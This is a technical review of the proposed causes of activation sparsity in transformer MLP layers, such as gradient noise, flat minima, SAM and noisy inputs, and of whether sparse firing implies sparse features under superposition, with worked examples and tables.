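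The drift occurred in a five-layer network trained on random inputs and random targets. The average weight became negative with ReLU, GELU and SiLU, except in the first layer, whose inputs hadn't passed through an activation function. This shows that the weights can drift without natural data. The experiment tracked gradients and weights, so it doesn't show how many neurons switched off as a result.

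Weight drift is a less certain explanation for sparsity in transformers. The input weights of a transformer's MLP multiply a normalised token vector, which has both positive and negative entries. In this respect they resemble the first layer of the five-layer network, whose weights didn't drift. Transformers also have skip connections, which add a block's input back to its output. Adding a skip connection to a small MLP left the drift much the same but lowered the share of zero activations from about 60% to about 40%, making the network slightly denser than an untrained one.

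The results on normalisation are also mixed. According to the researchers, subtracting the mean during normalisation suppresses the drift. In a ResNet with batch normalisation, which subtracts each neuron's average over a batch, only about 44% of pre-activations were negative. But layer normalisation, which subtracts the average over a vector's entries, barely changed the figure in a small MLP (68.6% negative with it and 70.8% without). The GPT model reached 89% despite its skip connections, so something other than this drift may cause much of its sparsity.

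### Labels can switch neurons off too

Momentum keeps an optimizer moving in the direction of its recent steps, so it could carry a neuron past zero even after the gradient has become small. *The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU* (Arnekvist, Carvalho and colleagues, 2020) analyses how this can happen in a model with a single ReLU, and also reports experiments in which neurons died more easily when the targets hardly varied.

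The clearest proofs that neurons switch off under ordinary labels involve the label term, which averages to zero in Li and colleagues' theorem. *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (2023) considers a network that learns to imitate a single ReLU neuron. The target is never negative, so a hidden neuron with a negative output weight can only move the output in the wrong direction. The paper proves that every such neuron becomes inactive on all the training examples early in training, while initially active neurons with a positive output weight become active on all of them. If the two kinds are equally common, about half of the neurons are still active on each example, so this process alone wouldn't produce the low fraction of active neurons seen in transformers.

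*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) proves a similar result for two-layer networks with small initial weights. After the first gradient step, the neurons tracked in the proof remain active on examples with positive labels and become inactive on those with negative labels. In both proofs, the labels determine which neurons switch off or which examples they switch off on. The data could therefore strongly influence the pattern of activity even if the initial shrinking happens with any data.

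No one has traced the zero crossings of neurons' pre-activations in a transformer to a particular cause. Large training steps, a shared direction in the inputs, momentum and the labels could each contribute. Other researchers have proposed gradient noise and flat minima, which could also contribute. Separating these causes would require changing one at a time in the same model and recording which neurons' pre-activations cross zero on which tokens.

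## Do noise and flat minima explain the sparsity?

Noise and flat minima may contribute to activation sparsity, but nobody has shown that they cause it in an ordinary transformer. Adding noise to a small language model makes its MLP layers sparser. The case for flat minima is weaker because it relies on an identity that holds for any ReLU network, and on measurements in which the model became less flat while its neurons switched off.

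A flat minimum is a set of parameters around which the loss rises slowly in most directions. The explanations based on noise and flatness could apply throughout training, whereas the theorem about early gradients is exact only before the first update. Noise and flatness might also explain what pushes a neuron's pre-activation past zero.

### Large steps keep gradient noise alive

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, so every step is partly random. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, studied what this noise does when the steps are large. The parameters can then jump between the sides of a valley in the loss instead of settling at the bottom. The training loss stays roughly constant until the step size is lowered, but the network keeps changing. The same image network ended with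 a test error of 12% or 35%, depending on the step size and its schedule.

An SGD step on one example has the same effect as a step on the whole dataset with the labels randomly altered in proportion to the model's errors. The noise in SGD therefore disappears as the model comes to fit its data perfectly. Large steps prevent this by keeping the loss high.

The firmest results are for diagonal linear networks, which have no activation function. Each hidden unit receives one input xᵢ, and the output is

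f(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ vᵢ xᵢ

The noise in uᵢ is proportional to vᵢ, and the noise in vᵢ is proportional to uᵢ. Noise that scales with the weights tends to shrink them. Suppose each step multiplies a number by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The two factors average to 1, so the average over many runs doesn't change. But one increase and one decrease together multiply the number by 0.75, so a run with ten of each ends at about 6% of its starting value, and the average stays up only because a few runs get many more increases than decreases.

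In 2022, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues proved that, for a similar model of the noise and under certain assumptions about the data, the products uᵢvᵢ shrink to zero wherever they are zero in the sparsest solution. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw this in a network with 200 inputs, of which only 20 mattered, when they trained it by SGD with large steps. SGD with small steps didn't find the sparse solution, and large steps without noise generally didn't either.

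This is a different kind of sparsity from the one in T5. If uᵢvᵢ is zero, hidden unit i contributes nothing on any input, like the dead neurons in layer A of the made-up example. The proof doesn't cover neurons that are active on some tokens and inactive on others.

The researchers conjecture that noise could make each neuron in a ReLU network active on fewer examples. The gradient of the output with respect to a neuron's weights is zero on every example where the neuron is inactive. If noise shrinks these gradients as it shrinks the weights of a diagonal network, it could do so by making the neuron inactive on more examples. The need to fit the data would keep the useful neurons active.

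The experiments fit this conjecture. In DenseNets, which are convolutional image networks, large steps typically brought the researchers' measure of sparsity in the last block down to 10–20%, compared with 50–60% for small steps. The measure kept falling gradually while the steps stayed large. It counts neurons whose activations have a correlation of at least 0.95 as one, so it can be lower than the active fraction. If 60 of 100 neurons are active but form 15 groups of near-copies, the measure is 15%. Some of the drop could therefore come from neurons becoming more alike.

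None of these networks was a transformer. Gradient noise should persist in language models even without large steps, since their loss stays well above zero. Training on random data also produces this noise, so this account is compatible with the sparsity of vision transformers trained on random images. The evidence on step size in transformers is mixed. Wild and Anderson found that lowering the peak learning rate left more neurons in use, but raising it didn't leave fewer.

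### Sharpness-aware minimisation lowers pre-activations

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that looks for flat minima deliberately. At each step, it moves the parameters a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. For small ρ, this is approximately the same as minimising

loss + ρ · (length of the loss gradient)

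Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, worked out the consequences for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, one output and squared-error loss. If neuron i has pre-activation pᵢ and output weight vᵢ, the gradient of the network's output f has squared length

‖∇f‖² = Σᵢ ReLU(pᵢ)² + ‖x‖² Σ_{active i} vᵢ²

The loss gradient is this gradient times the error f − y, so SAM can shorten it by reducing the activations. With step size η, every update on an example x contains a term that lowers pᵢ by

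η ρ · (|f − y| / ‖∇f‖) · ReLU(pᵢ) · ‖x‖²

The rest of the update fits the data and can push pᵢ either way.

Unlike the theorem about early gradients, this result doesn't require averaging over random weights, and it holds at every step. The effect is strongest at the start of training, when errors are large. But the downward push is still proportional to the activation, so it fades as the pre-activation approaches zero.

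Minimizing the second sum in ‖∇f‖² would favour sparsity more directly, because it adds up vᵢ² over the active neurons only. Take two active neurons with pre-activations of 2 and 1, output weights of 0.5 and an input of length 1. The first sum is 5 and the second is 0.5. Halving both pre-activations reduces the first sum to 1.25 but leaves the second at 0.5. Changing the pre-activations affects the second sum only when one of them crosses zero, so this sum provides no gradient to move a neuron towards zero.

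However, neurons did switch off when the researchers trained a network with 100 hidden neurons to imitate one with three. With the strongest SAM setting, 90 of the 100 neurons were inactive on every training example. The overall length of the neurons' weights grew as ρ increased, so SAM was not acting like weight decay, a common method that pulls all weights towards zero.

The other 90 neurons were never active on the training set, so this again resembles layer A. The results for deeper networks are inconclusive, because the researchers again counted the neurons that were active at least once. In the last block of a ResNet, this was 77% of neurons with strong SAM and 100% without it. A vision transformer with GELU showed no decrease. This count doesn't measure how many neurons are active on each token, so SAM could have made the transformer sparser without changing the count.

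### Noisy inputs can push neurons past zero

In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (2023), Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues added random noise to a network's inputs. Their main network had one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and learned to reconstruct the original input from the noisy version.

Noise in the input becomes noise in each neuron's pre-activation. An active neuron passes it on to the output, while a neuron far below zero blocks it. The table shows what happens to a neuron's activation if the noise in its pre-activation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1:

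| Pre-activation without noise | Average shift in activation | Mean squared change in activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| −2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Noise shifts the average ReLU output most when the pre-activation is zero, because ReLU cuts off the negative half of the noise and keeps the positive half. The mean squared change in the output keeps falling as the pre-activation moves from positive to negative. A neuron that isn't needed for an input therefore adds the least error when its pre-activation is strongly negative. A needed neuron should have a pre-activation well above zero, where noise rarely switches it off. This pressure remains when the pre-activation reaches zero, unlike the pressure in the early-gradient theorem and in SAM.

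The researchers also derive that training with noise favours neurons that respond to different properties of the input. All the neurons receive the same input noise, so two active neurons with similar input weights make related errors, which can add up.

A network with 10,000 hidden neurons behaved largely as this analysis predicts. The more noise it received, the fewer neurons were active on each image. No neurons were dead when the network first became sparse. With Adam, many neurons died if training continued long enough, but only after the network had become sparse. The network stayed sparse when the researchers gradually removed the noise.

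They also trained small GPT-2 models with three layers, adding noise in front of every MLP and removing it after 200,000 steps. One noise level gave these active fractions, with no dead neurons and no significant loss of performance:

| Layer | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|
| First | 17% | 6% |
| Second | 18% | 2% |
| Third | 30% | 13% |

This is the best evidence that noise can produce the kind of sparsity seen in T5, where different tokens activate different neurons. But in the models without added noise, the share of active neurons was already well below the 50% of an untrained layer, so added noise strengthens the sparsity but isn't necessary for it.

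In some deeper networks, the noise mainly killed neurons, leaving them inactive on every input. AlexNet, an older convolutional network, became sparser this way, but its validation accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points, and removing the noise did not restore it.

The noise also has to be large enough. Earlier researchers had shown that adding very small noise is roughly equivalent to penalizing how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input. Bricken and colleagues report that training with this penalty alone doesn't produce sparsity. A likely reason is that, as with SAM, a tiny shift in an active neuron's pre-activation doesn't change ReLU's slope, so the penalty doesn't directly push the neuron towards zero. Larger noise pushes some neurons across the threshold, so the loss depends on how far they are from it.

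### Why flat minima might favour inactive neurons

Ordinary training adds no such noise to an MLP's inputs, but gradient noise keeps changing the weights of earlier layers, which has a similar effect on later ones. Peng and colleagues developed this idea in a 2023 paper. At a flat minimum, small changes to the earlier weights don't raise the loss much. The later layers must therefore tolerate small changes in their inputs, and one way to do so is to have many neurons with zero slope.

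A layer could become tolerant in other ways, for example by having small weights, but the researchers cite evidence that weights tend to grow during training. A layer could also be tolerant if the gradients lay mostly in directions in which its weight matrix is weak. The researchers argue against this with measurements of the matrices in ViT and T5, where most of the nonzero eigenvalues differed by a factor of at most 100, but a range that wide still leaves a lot of room for this alternative.

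The 2023 theory proves that certain measures of sparsity can be large only if the curvature of the loss is also large. It assumes, following earlier work, that training reduces this curvature. Its 2026 successor replaces the bounds with an exact equality.

### A count equals a total divided by an average

The equality is easiest to derive for a network that processes one token per example. For neuron i, let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to its activation. If the neuron is active, its ReLU has slope 1, so the gradient for its input weights is gᵢx, with squared length gᵢ²‖x‖². If the neuron is inactive, the gradient is zero. The squared length of the gradient for all the layer's input weights is therefore

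‖∇_K loss‖² = Σ_{active i} gᵢ²‖x‖²

where K is the matrix of input weights.

Now average both sides over the training examples. The right-hand side becomes the average number of active neurons, N, times the average of gᵢ²‖x‖² over all cases in which a neuron is active. Dividing by that average gives

N = E[‖∇_K loss‖²] / E[gᵢ²‖x‖² | neuron i active]

Suppose a layer has three active neurons on a single example, with gradients of 0.5, 1 and −1.5, and the input has squared length 4. The neurons contribute 1, 4 and 9 to the numerator:

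| | Value |
|---|---|
| Numerator: total contribution | 14 |
| Denominator: average contribution per active neuron | 14/3 ≈ 4.67 |
| Total divided by average | 3 |

The identity gives the number of active neurons by dividing a total by the average per active neuron. It holds in an untrained network with half its neurons active and in a trained one with 3% active, and it would also hold if training made the network denser. It therefore can't explain why neurons switch off. An explanation has to show why the numerator and denominator change as they do.

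The identity also can't be used to predict what happens when one of the quantities in it changes. If the input vector doubles in length and the gradients gᵢ stay the same, the three contributions become 4, 16 and 36. The total is then 56 and the average is 18.67, but the count is still 3 because the input's length scales the numerator and the denominator by the same factor.

### How the numerator measures flatness

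The numerator is an average squared gradient, but Peng and colleagues show that it is also related to curvature. With cross-entropy, the loss on an example is −log q, where q is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Differentiating twice and adding up the curvature over all the parameters in question (written tr) gives

‖∇ loss‖² = tr(∇² loss) + tr(∇² q) / q

The first term on the right, averaged over the training set, is a standard measure of flatness, with lower values meaning flatter. The researchers treat the second term as a flatness measure too and call the sum of the two terms "augmented flatness". The second term averages to zero if the labels occur with exactly the probabilities the model predicts, because those probabilities always sum to 1 and so their curvatures cancel. Otherwise, augmented flatness and ordinary flatness can differ.

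In a transformer, all tokens share the same MLP weights, so their gradients can cancel. If two tokens have gradients of 3 and −3 for the same weight, the total gradient is 0, although both tokens contribute active neurons to the count. The analysis therefore uses a hypothetical network with a separate copy of the MLP for each token, where the squared gradients add up to 9 + 9 = 18. The original model can be flat when this copied network is not. The numerator for a transformer is the augmented flatness of the copied network, which measures how well the model tolerates independent weight noise for each token.

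### Less flat, but sparser

Peng and colleagues tracked the numerator and denominator while training ReLU vision transformers on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The numerator rose, especially early on, so the models became less flat by this measure. The denominator rose faster, and the number of active neurons fell. For example, if the numerator tripled and the denominator grew thirtyfold, the number of active neurons would fall to a tenth of its original value.

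These measurements don't fit the simplest version of the account, in which training moves towards flatter parameters and switches neurons off as it does so. A subtler version could still be right. Learning may make the loss more sensitive to each active neuron, which raises the denominator. If the noise in SGD also resists increases in sharpness, reducing the number of active neurons would limit the rise in the numerator. Peng and colleagues suggest something similar, but they call their argument a "sketchy conjecture" and say they have no theoretical explanation for the measured changes.

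Sparsity could also cause part of the rise in the denominator. The denominator is an average over active neurons, so it goes up when neurons with small gradients switch off. If the neuron that contributes 1 in the example above switched off, the average would rise from 4.67 to 6.5, even though the other two hadn't changed. Measuring the averages doesn't show whether large gradients made neurons switch off or the switching off left only neurons with large gradients.

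Late in the ImageNet run, the trend partly reversed and more neurons became active. The researchers suspect that the denominator grew more slowly because layer normalisation was shrinking the inputs to the MLPs. But smaller inputs also reduce the numerator, so this explains the reversal only if something else kept the numerator from falling.

### Training prefers zero slope to zero activation

The identity counts neurons with nonzero slope rather than nonzero activation. Peng and colleagues use the term "derivative sparsity" for when most slopes are zero. With ReLU, this is the same as activation sparsity, because the slope is zero exactly when the activation is. To separate the two, the researchers designed activation functions that are flat over some range but not zero there.

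Each function has a plateau in the middle and rises on both sides of it. The researchers shifted each function left or right by 1.6 and up or down by 1.6, so a neuron on the plateau has a slope of zero but an activation of 1.6 or −1.6. Judging by where one of the shifted functions crosses zero, the plateau runs from 0 to 3.2 when shifted right and from −3.2 to 0 when shifted left. If the starting pre-activations are symmetric around zero, roughly half of them would therefore already be on the plateau.

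The researchers tested the four combinations of shifts in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. The derivatives stayed sparse wherever the activation function's plateau was, but the activations did not. In deep MLP layers, at least 70% of the derivatives became zero, while in most layers at least 70% of the activations were nonzero.

Accounts in which training simply lowers activations predict a different result. With the plateau shifted right and up, the function equals zero at a pre-activation of about −1.05, where its slope is steep. For pre-activations below the plateau, the expected gradient at the start of training would push towards −1.05. The pre-activations instead gathered on the plateau, where the activation is 1.6, so a general tendency towards smaller activations did not move them there.

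However, flat minima aren't the only possible explanation for this result. Bricken and colleagues also expect noise to push pre-activations into regions where the activation function has little slope, since a flat region blocks noise whatever its output value. The models also included an extra set of biases meant to strengthen gradient noise, so the shifted functions might have had a weaker effect in an ordinary transformer. The experiment used a small image dataset, so it is unclear whether language models would behave the same way.

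### Modifications that make transformers sparser

Peng and colleagues also used their theory to design three changes to the transformer:

- They kept the scale factors in layer normalisation at 1 or above, so that the inputs to the MLPs couldn't shrink.
- They added a separate trainable bias vector to each token position before every MLP. Because tokens don't share these vectors, the gradient noise in them should vary more from token to token.
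- They replaced ReLU with a function they call JSReLU, which is 0 for negative z and z + z²/2 for positive z.

JSReLU addresses the problem that ReLU's slope stays at 1 until the neuron switches off. While the neuron is active, JSReLU's slope is 1 + z, where z is the pre-activation. The slope therefore falls from 3 towards 1 as z falls from 2 towards 0, then drops to 0 when the neuron switches off. Any pressure towards smaller slopes would therefore move active neurons towards zero. Squared ReLU's slope also falls with z, but in preliminary tests it left more small nonzero activations and fewer exact zeros. The researchers think this is because its slope is already tiny near zero, so switching the neuron off barely reduces it further.

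With all three changes, every model they trained from scratch became sparser:

| Model and data | Active, standard | Active, modified | Performance, standard | Performance, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, ImageNet | 8.7% | 5.5% | 77.35% accuracy | 76.77% accuracy |
| Swin-Base, ImageNet | 5.7% | 4.1% | 79.75% accuracy | 79.82% accuracy |
| ViT-Large, Places365 | 3.9% | 1.8% | 54.81% accuracy | 54.60% accuracy |
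| ViT-Base, captioned web images | 9.2% | 7.5% | Loss of 0.984 | Loss of 1.067 |
| T5-Base, web text | 29.9% | 18.0% | Loss of 4.88 | Loss of 4.78 |

The improvement in T5 may not carry over to a T5 that becomes sparse in the usual way. The baseline was unusually dense, with 29.9% of neurons active, whereas Li and colleagues found 2.7% active in T5-Base after the same number of steps. Even the modified model has several times as many active neurons as their unmodified model. The result also comes from only one training run per model.

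The changes worked less well on models that were already trained. After further training with the changes, the T5 model fell from 29.9% to 19.9% active, and its loss was close to that of a model trained further without them. But the ImageNet model became denser, rising from 8.7% to 10.2% active, and lost almost three points of accuracy. Further training without the changes made it even denser, at 12.2%.

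These experiments go beyond the identity because they change the network and observe whether sparsity follows. They show that the theory helps find changes that increase sparsity, but they are weaker evidence that flatness is the reason. As the example with the longer input showed, larger inputs don't lower the count if everything else stays the same. They would lower it if training held the numerator roughly steady, which a flatness explanation needs to establish. But larger inputs could also increase sparsity for other reasons, such as by making each update to the input weights larger.

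The main experiments also applied all the changes together. In a separate test on ImageNet, the researchers used JSReLU and the extra biases without restricting the scale factors or the biases. Sparsity improved much less, so the restrictions seem to matter for vision transformers. In T5, the scale factors were about the same with or without the restriction, so the improvement there must have come mainly from JSReLU and the extra biases.

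### Which experiments would separate the explanations?

Varying the batch size would be a good test of whether gradient noise causes the sparsity. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise without changing the expected gradient, so the early push on active neurons should stay the same on average. If noise causes the sparsity, transformers trained with larger batches but the same learning rate and number of steps should have more active neurons. In one of the simpler networks that Bricken and colleagues trained with noisy inputs, a large batch combined with a low learning rate did leave about 50% of neurons active, but that network had one hidden layer and was trained with plain SGD.

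Researchers could test the flatness explanation by penalising the numerator, adding the squared gradients for each token's copy of the input weights to the loss. By the identity, a lower numerator requires fewer active neurons, smaller contributions from each one, or both. If training mostly reduced the contributions but not the number of active neurons, a preference for flatness would be a poor explanation for sparsity. Running the experiment with both ReLU and JSReLU would show whether ReLU's constant slope hinders sparsity.

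Activation functions that are flat at both ends could help separate the effect of noise from that of the early push towards lower activations. The sigmoid is flat where its output is near 0 or 1. Noise should drive its pre-activations towards either end, while the expected gradient at initialisation pushes them all down. The downward shift in Li and colleagues' BERT model with the sigmoid fits the early push better, but this result comes from only one layer of one model, and the sigmoid's output at the lower end is also close to zero. A function with two plateaus at equal distances above and below zero would be a cleaner test.

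Recording which neurons are active on which tokens in each of these experiments would also help. Diagonal networks and SAM's two-layer network became sparse by silencing units on every input, whereas all the neurons in T5's first layer remain in use. An explanation for T5 has to account for neurons that switch off on most tokens but still switch on for others. So far, only the experiments with added noise have produced this pattern in a language model.

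## Does sparse firing show that features are sparse?

Sparse firing alone doesn't show that features are sparse. A layer can have few active neurons even when half of the features it encodes are present. It can also use all of its neurons to represent a single feature. But if each active feature switches on its own small set of neurons, a low active fraction limits how many neurons each feature can use. The explanations based on gradients, noise and flat minima don't establish whether transformers work this way, because they mostly don't specify what the neurons represent.

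### More features than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues start from three assumptions about the features a model could use. Most features are rarely present (few tokens refer to Martin Luther King, for example), there are more of them than neurons, and some matter more than others. The researchers studied the consequences in small networks that compress a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h, then try to recover the list:

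h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features if all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

A two-feature example shows why rare features can share space. Suppose the features share one dimension, with directions 1 and −1, so their values x₁ and x₂ combine as h = x₁ − x₂. The network recovers x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h). If only one feature is active, both outputs are correct, because ReLU sets the inactive feature's negative input to 0. If both features are active with a value of 1, h is 0 and the network misses both.

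Suppose each of the two features is active with probability p, independently of the other, and has a value of 1 whenever it is active. If they share a dimension, the squared error is 2 when both are active, which happens with probability p², so the average error is 2p². A network that stores only x₁ and always outputs zero for x₂ has an average error of p. At p = 0.5, both errors are 0.5. At p = 0.01, sharing the dimension gives an error of 0.0002 instead of 0.01.

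*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* uses colours to illustrate the problem with dense features. Red, green and blue get three evenly spaced directions in a plane, so equal amounts of all three cancel out. A dark red (one-third red and nothing else) and a salmon (full red, two-thirds green and two-thirds blue) have the same vector. If at most two of the three colours can be present, the vector can only represent dark red.

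The paper also proves how sparse on-off features must be for a network like the one above to identify the active ones. If features are active at random and their directions are well spread, the network succeeds with high probability when the number of active features is well below d/log n, for d dimensions and n features. Guaranteeing success for every combination of active features requires a stricter limit, which grows only as the square root of d. For 50 evenly spread directions in 25 dimensions, this guarantee covers any combination of up to three active features, although the paper shows one combination of six that also works.

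None of this depends on how many neurons are active. The vector h has no activation function, so rotating it, and the weights to match, doesn't change the network's output. One active feature might make a single entry of h nonzero before the rotation and every entry nonzero afterwards.

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with ReLU on the hidden layer. ReLU acts on each entry separately, so rotating the layer would change the output, and many neurons came to represent one feature each. When they made the features rarer, neurons began to represent several. Such a neuron is active more often than any one of its features is present. For example, a neuron that responds to 20 independent features, each present on 0.1% of tokens, is active on about 2% of tokens.

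### Few active neurons, many active features, and the reverse

Sparse features can produce dense firing, as an example with two neurons shows. Suppose feature A adds (1, 1) to their pre-activations, feature B adds (1, −1), and both neurons have a bias of 2. The activations are (2, 2) when neither feature is present, (3, 3) for A and (3, 1) for B. Both neurons are always active, but A can be recovered by halving their sum and subtracting 2, and B by halving their difference. A hundred neurons could represent a hundred features in the same way, and every neuron would be active even when only one feature was present. Elhage and colleagues observed something similar in a trained network. When they added biases to the hidden layer, the biases all became positive during training, so ReLU no longer set any activations to zero.

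Neurons can also fire sparsely when the features they encode are not sparse. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) discusses ways to encode 16 objects, one for each combination of four shapes and four colours. One code gives each object its own neuron, so only one of 16 neurons is active at a time. If the objects are numbered from 0 to 15 in binary, each of the four digits is 1 for exactly eight objects, and the sum of those eight neurons' activations gives the digit. Five such groups have 80 neurons, of which only 5 are active at a time, but they encode 20 yes-or-no properties that are each true half of the time.

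One could object that these properties aren't features. Olah, for example, doesn't think the code with one neuron per object has a red feature, even though a linear readout could detect "red" in it. On this view, the 80 neurons represent 80 sparse features. Both descriptions fit the activations exactly, so whether the features are sparse depends on which properties count as features. Dictionary learning is designed to favour the sparse description.

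Finally, a neuron that is rarely active can still have several meanings. In their sparse autoencoder paper, Bricken and colleagues report training models with sparser activations to prevent this, in the extreme case with only one neuron active at a time. Individual neurons still responded to unrelated features.

They explain this with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together. Each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron is active only for feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but gives the other three tokens equal probability the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is active for both A and B, the model always gives two tokens equal probability, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that is active for two features, although its activation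 doesn't distinguish between them.

Putting these examples next to the simple case of one feature per neuron shows how far apart the two counts can be:

| Example | Neurons active | Features active |
|---|---|---|
| 100 features spread over 100 neurons, one present | 100% | 1% |
| 20 yes-or-no properties in five groups of 16 neurons | 6% | 50% |
| 100 features with one neuron each, three present | 3% | 3% |
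| 400 features shared among 100 neurons, one present | 1% | 0.25% |

Sparse firing guarantees one sparse description, in which the neurons are the features. If 83 of the 3,072 neurons in a T5-Base layer are active, the layer's activation vector is a sum of 83 neuron directions. Dictionary learning makes the stronger assumption that a larger set of directions gives a description that is sparse and easier to understand, and the number of active neurons is not evidence for that assumption.

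Nor does a neuron with several meanings show that the layer has more features than neurons. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a four-neuron network that learns to multiply two numbers, x and y. It can use the identity

xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²

and approximate the two squares with ReLU neurons. Each neuron then responds to both x and y, although the network has only two inputs to represent. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that noise or a penalty favouring sparsity can also produce polysemantic neurons without a shortage of dimensions. Some of the pressures that may make neurons fire rarely could therefore also mix their meanings.

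### How widely can an active feature spread?

The active fraction is more informative if we assume something about how features drive neurons. Suppose a layer has N neurons and a token has k active features. Each active feature drives s neurons chosen at random, and a neuron is active if at least one of these features drives it. A given feature misses a given neuron with probability 1 − s/N, so the expected share of active neurons is

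1 − (1 − s/N)^k

For a layer of 1,000 neurons, this gives:

| Active features | Neurons driven by each | Expected share of neurons active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 4.9% |
| 50 | 1 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 50 | 40.1% |

An active fraction of 5% is compatible with one active feature or with 50, so we can't infer the number of active features from it. It does limit how many neurons each feature can drive, because ten active features that each drove 50 neurons would activate about 40% of the layer. In T5-Base, where 2.7% of neurons are active on average, ten active features could drive only about eight neurons each. Even if every feature drove a single neuron, only about 84 features could be active.

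The limit depends heavily on the assumption that one feature is enough to activate a neuron. Suppose ten active features still push on 50 neurons each, but a neuron fires only if at least two of them push on it. The expected share of active neurons falls from 40.1% to 8.6%. If at least three are required, the share is only 1.2%, which is lower than T5's average even though each feature pushes on a twentieth of the layer.

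The groups of 16 neurons break the limit because a neuron there activates only when all four binary digits of its object match, so one true property isn't enough. About ten of their 20 properties are true at a time, and each is true for eight neurons. The formula would therefore predict that 65% of the neurons are active, but only 6% are.

Features might also share more neurons than they would if each feature's neurons were chosen at random. If related features tend to drive the same neurons, more features can be active while the same fraction of neurons fires. We would therefore need to know what makes individual neurons fire before applying the limit to a real model.

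### Do selective neurons make the link plausible?

Some evidence suggests that the simple assumption holds for some of a transformer's neurons. Li and colleagues found that most of T5's neurons are rarely active but not dead, as we would expect if many of them respond to rare properties of the text. OPT's token detectors are a clearer example, since a single word is enough to activate one.

ReLU also encourages features to align with neurons, as it did in the toy networks. Transcoders are networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output using a few active units, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many of their features are "neurons in disguise". It also cites earlier work in which small sets of neurons represent features such as particular pairs of adjacent tokens. For features like these, counting active neurons may be a reasonable way to limit the number of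 active features.

But sparse firing is only good evidence for sparse features if it would be unlikely without them. Vision transformers also fire sparsely when trained on random images and labels, and random pixels don't contain natural features, such as edges or objects, for neurons to detect.

A defender of the sparse-feature view could reply that a network can memorise random examples, and that each memorised example is an extremely rare feature. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) found this in toy networks compressing 10,000 features into two dimensions, where each feature was absent 99.9% of the time. With few training examples, the network arranged the examples as the corners of a regular polygon, while the features formed no clear pattern. With many examples, it stored five of the features as a pentagon and largely ignored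 the rest. In a replication by Adam Jermyn, the network switched from storing examples to storing features once each feature had appeared about ten times.

This reply could explain the sparsity of the vision transformers trained on a fixed set of random data, but not of the one trained on endless random data, which became sparse even though it had nothing to memorise. So a low active fraction can arise without any useful features. Features could still contribute to the sparsity of language models, but the active fraction alone isn't strong evidence that they do.

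### Similar functions with dense neurons

The effect of the activation function is another reason to doubt that sparse firing shows that features are sparse. OPT models trained with ReLU and SiLU reached similar accuracy with very different numbers of near-zero activations. If the number of active neurons closely matched the number of active features, these models would need very different numbers of active features to do the same task about equally well.

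*Sparse Transformer* (2026) shows more directly that a narrow, dense layer can imitate a wide, sparse one. The researchers took an MLP layer with 8,192 neurons from a language model that allows only a few neurons to be active at once. They trained an MLP with 1,024 neurons, and no limit on how many could be active, to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. The smaller MLP's normalised squared error was 0.078, where 0 would be a perfect copy.

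This result is compatible with superposition. Elhage and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks approximately simulate much larger, sparser ones, so they would expect dense firing when many sparse features share a few neurons. But if sparse features are compatible with both 3% and 50% of neurons being active, finding 3% does little to show that features are sparse.

### Features where there are no neurons

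Researchers now mostly apply dictionary learning to the residual stream, the per-token vector to which every attention and MLP block adds its output. The residual stream has no activation function, so it has no neurons that could fire. Any sparse features there would have to be sparse in a different sense from the one measured in MLP layers.

Sparse firing is still connected to sparse features. In T5-Base, the average MLP adds the output weights of about 83 neurons to the residual stream, which has 768 dimensions. As in a sparse dictionary, the result is a sum of a few directions chosen from a set that has more directions than the space has dimensions.

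However, the sum grows with every layer. If each of the encoder's 12 layers has about 83 active neurons, the residual stream contains around 1,000 neuron outputs by the end, more than its 768 dimensions, plus whatever attention adds. If the residual stream still has a sparse description at that point, its features can't simply be individual neurons. Many neurons would have to combine into fewer features.

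Feature sparsity can also be tested without looking at neurons. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) studied the token embeddings of several language models, which are the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. They tried to describe each embedding as a combination of a few features. Their preferred measure roughly divides the sum of the feature strengths in each description by the largest strength, with a penalty for whatever the description fails to reproduce. A perfect description with strengths of 2, 2 and 1 scores 2.5.

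All the embeddings scored much lower than random vectors drawn from a normal distribution, as they should if each consists of a few features. Since embeddings have no activation function, this is evidence for sparse features that doesn't depend on sparse firing. But when the true features greatly outnumber the dimensions, sparse data start to look normally distributed, so the test may work worst under superposition.

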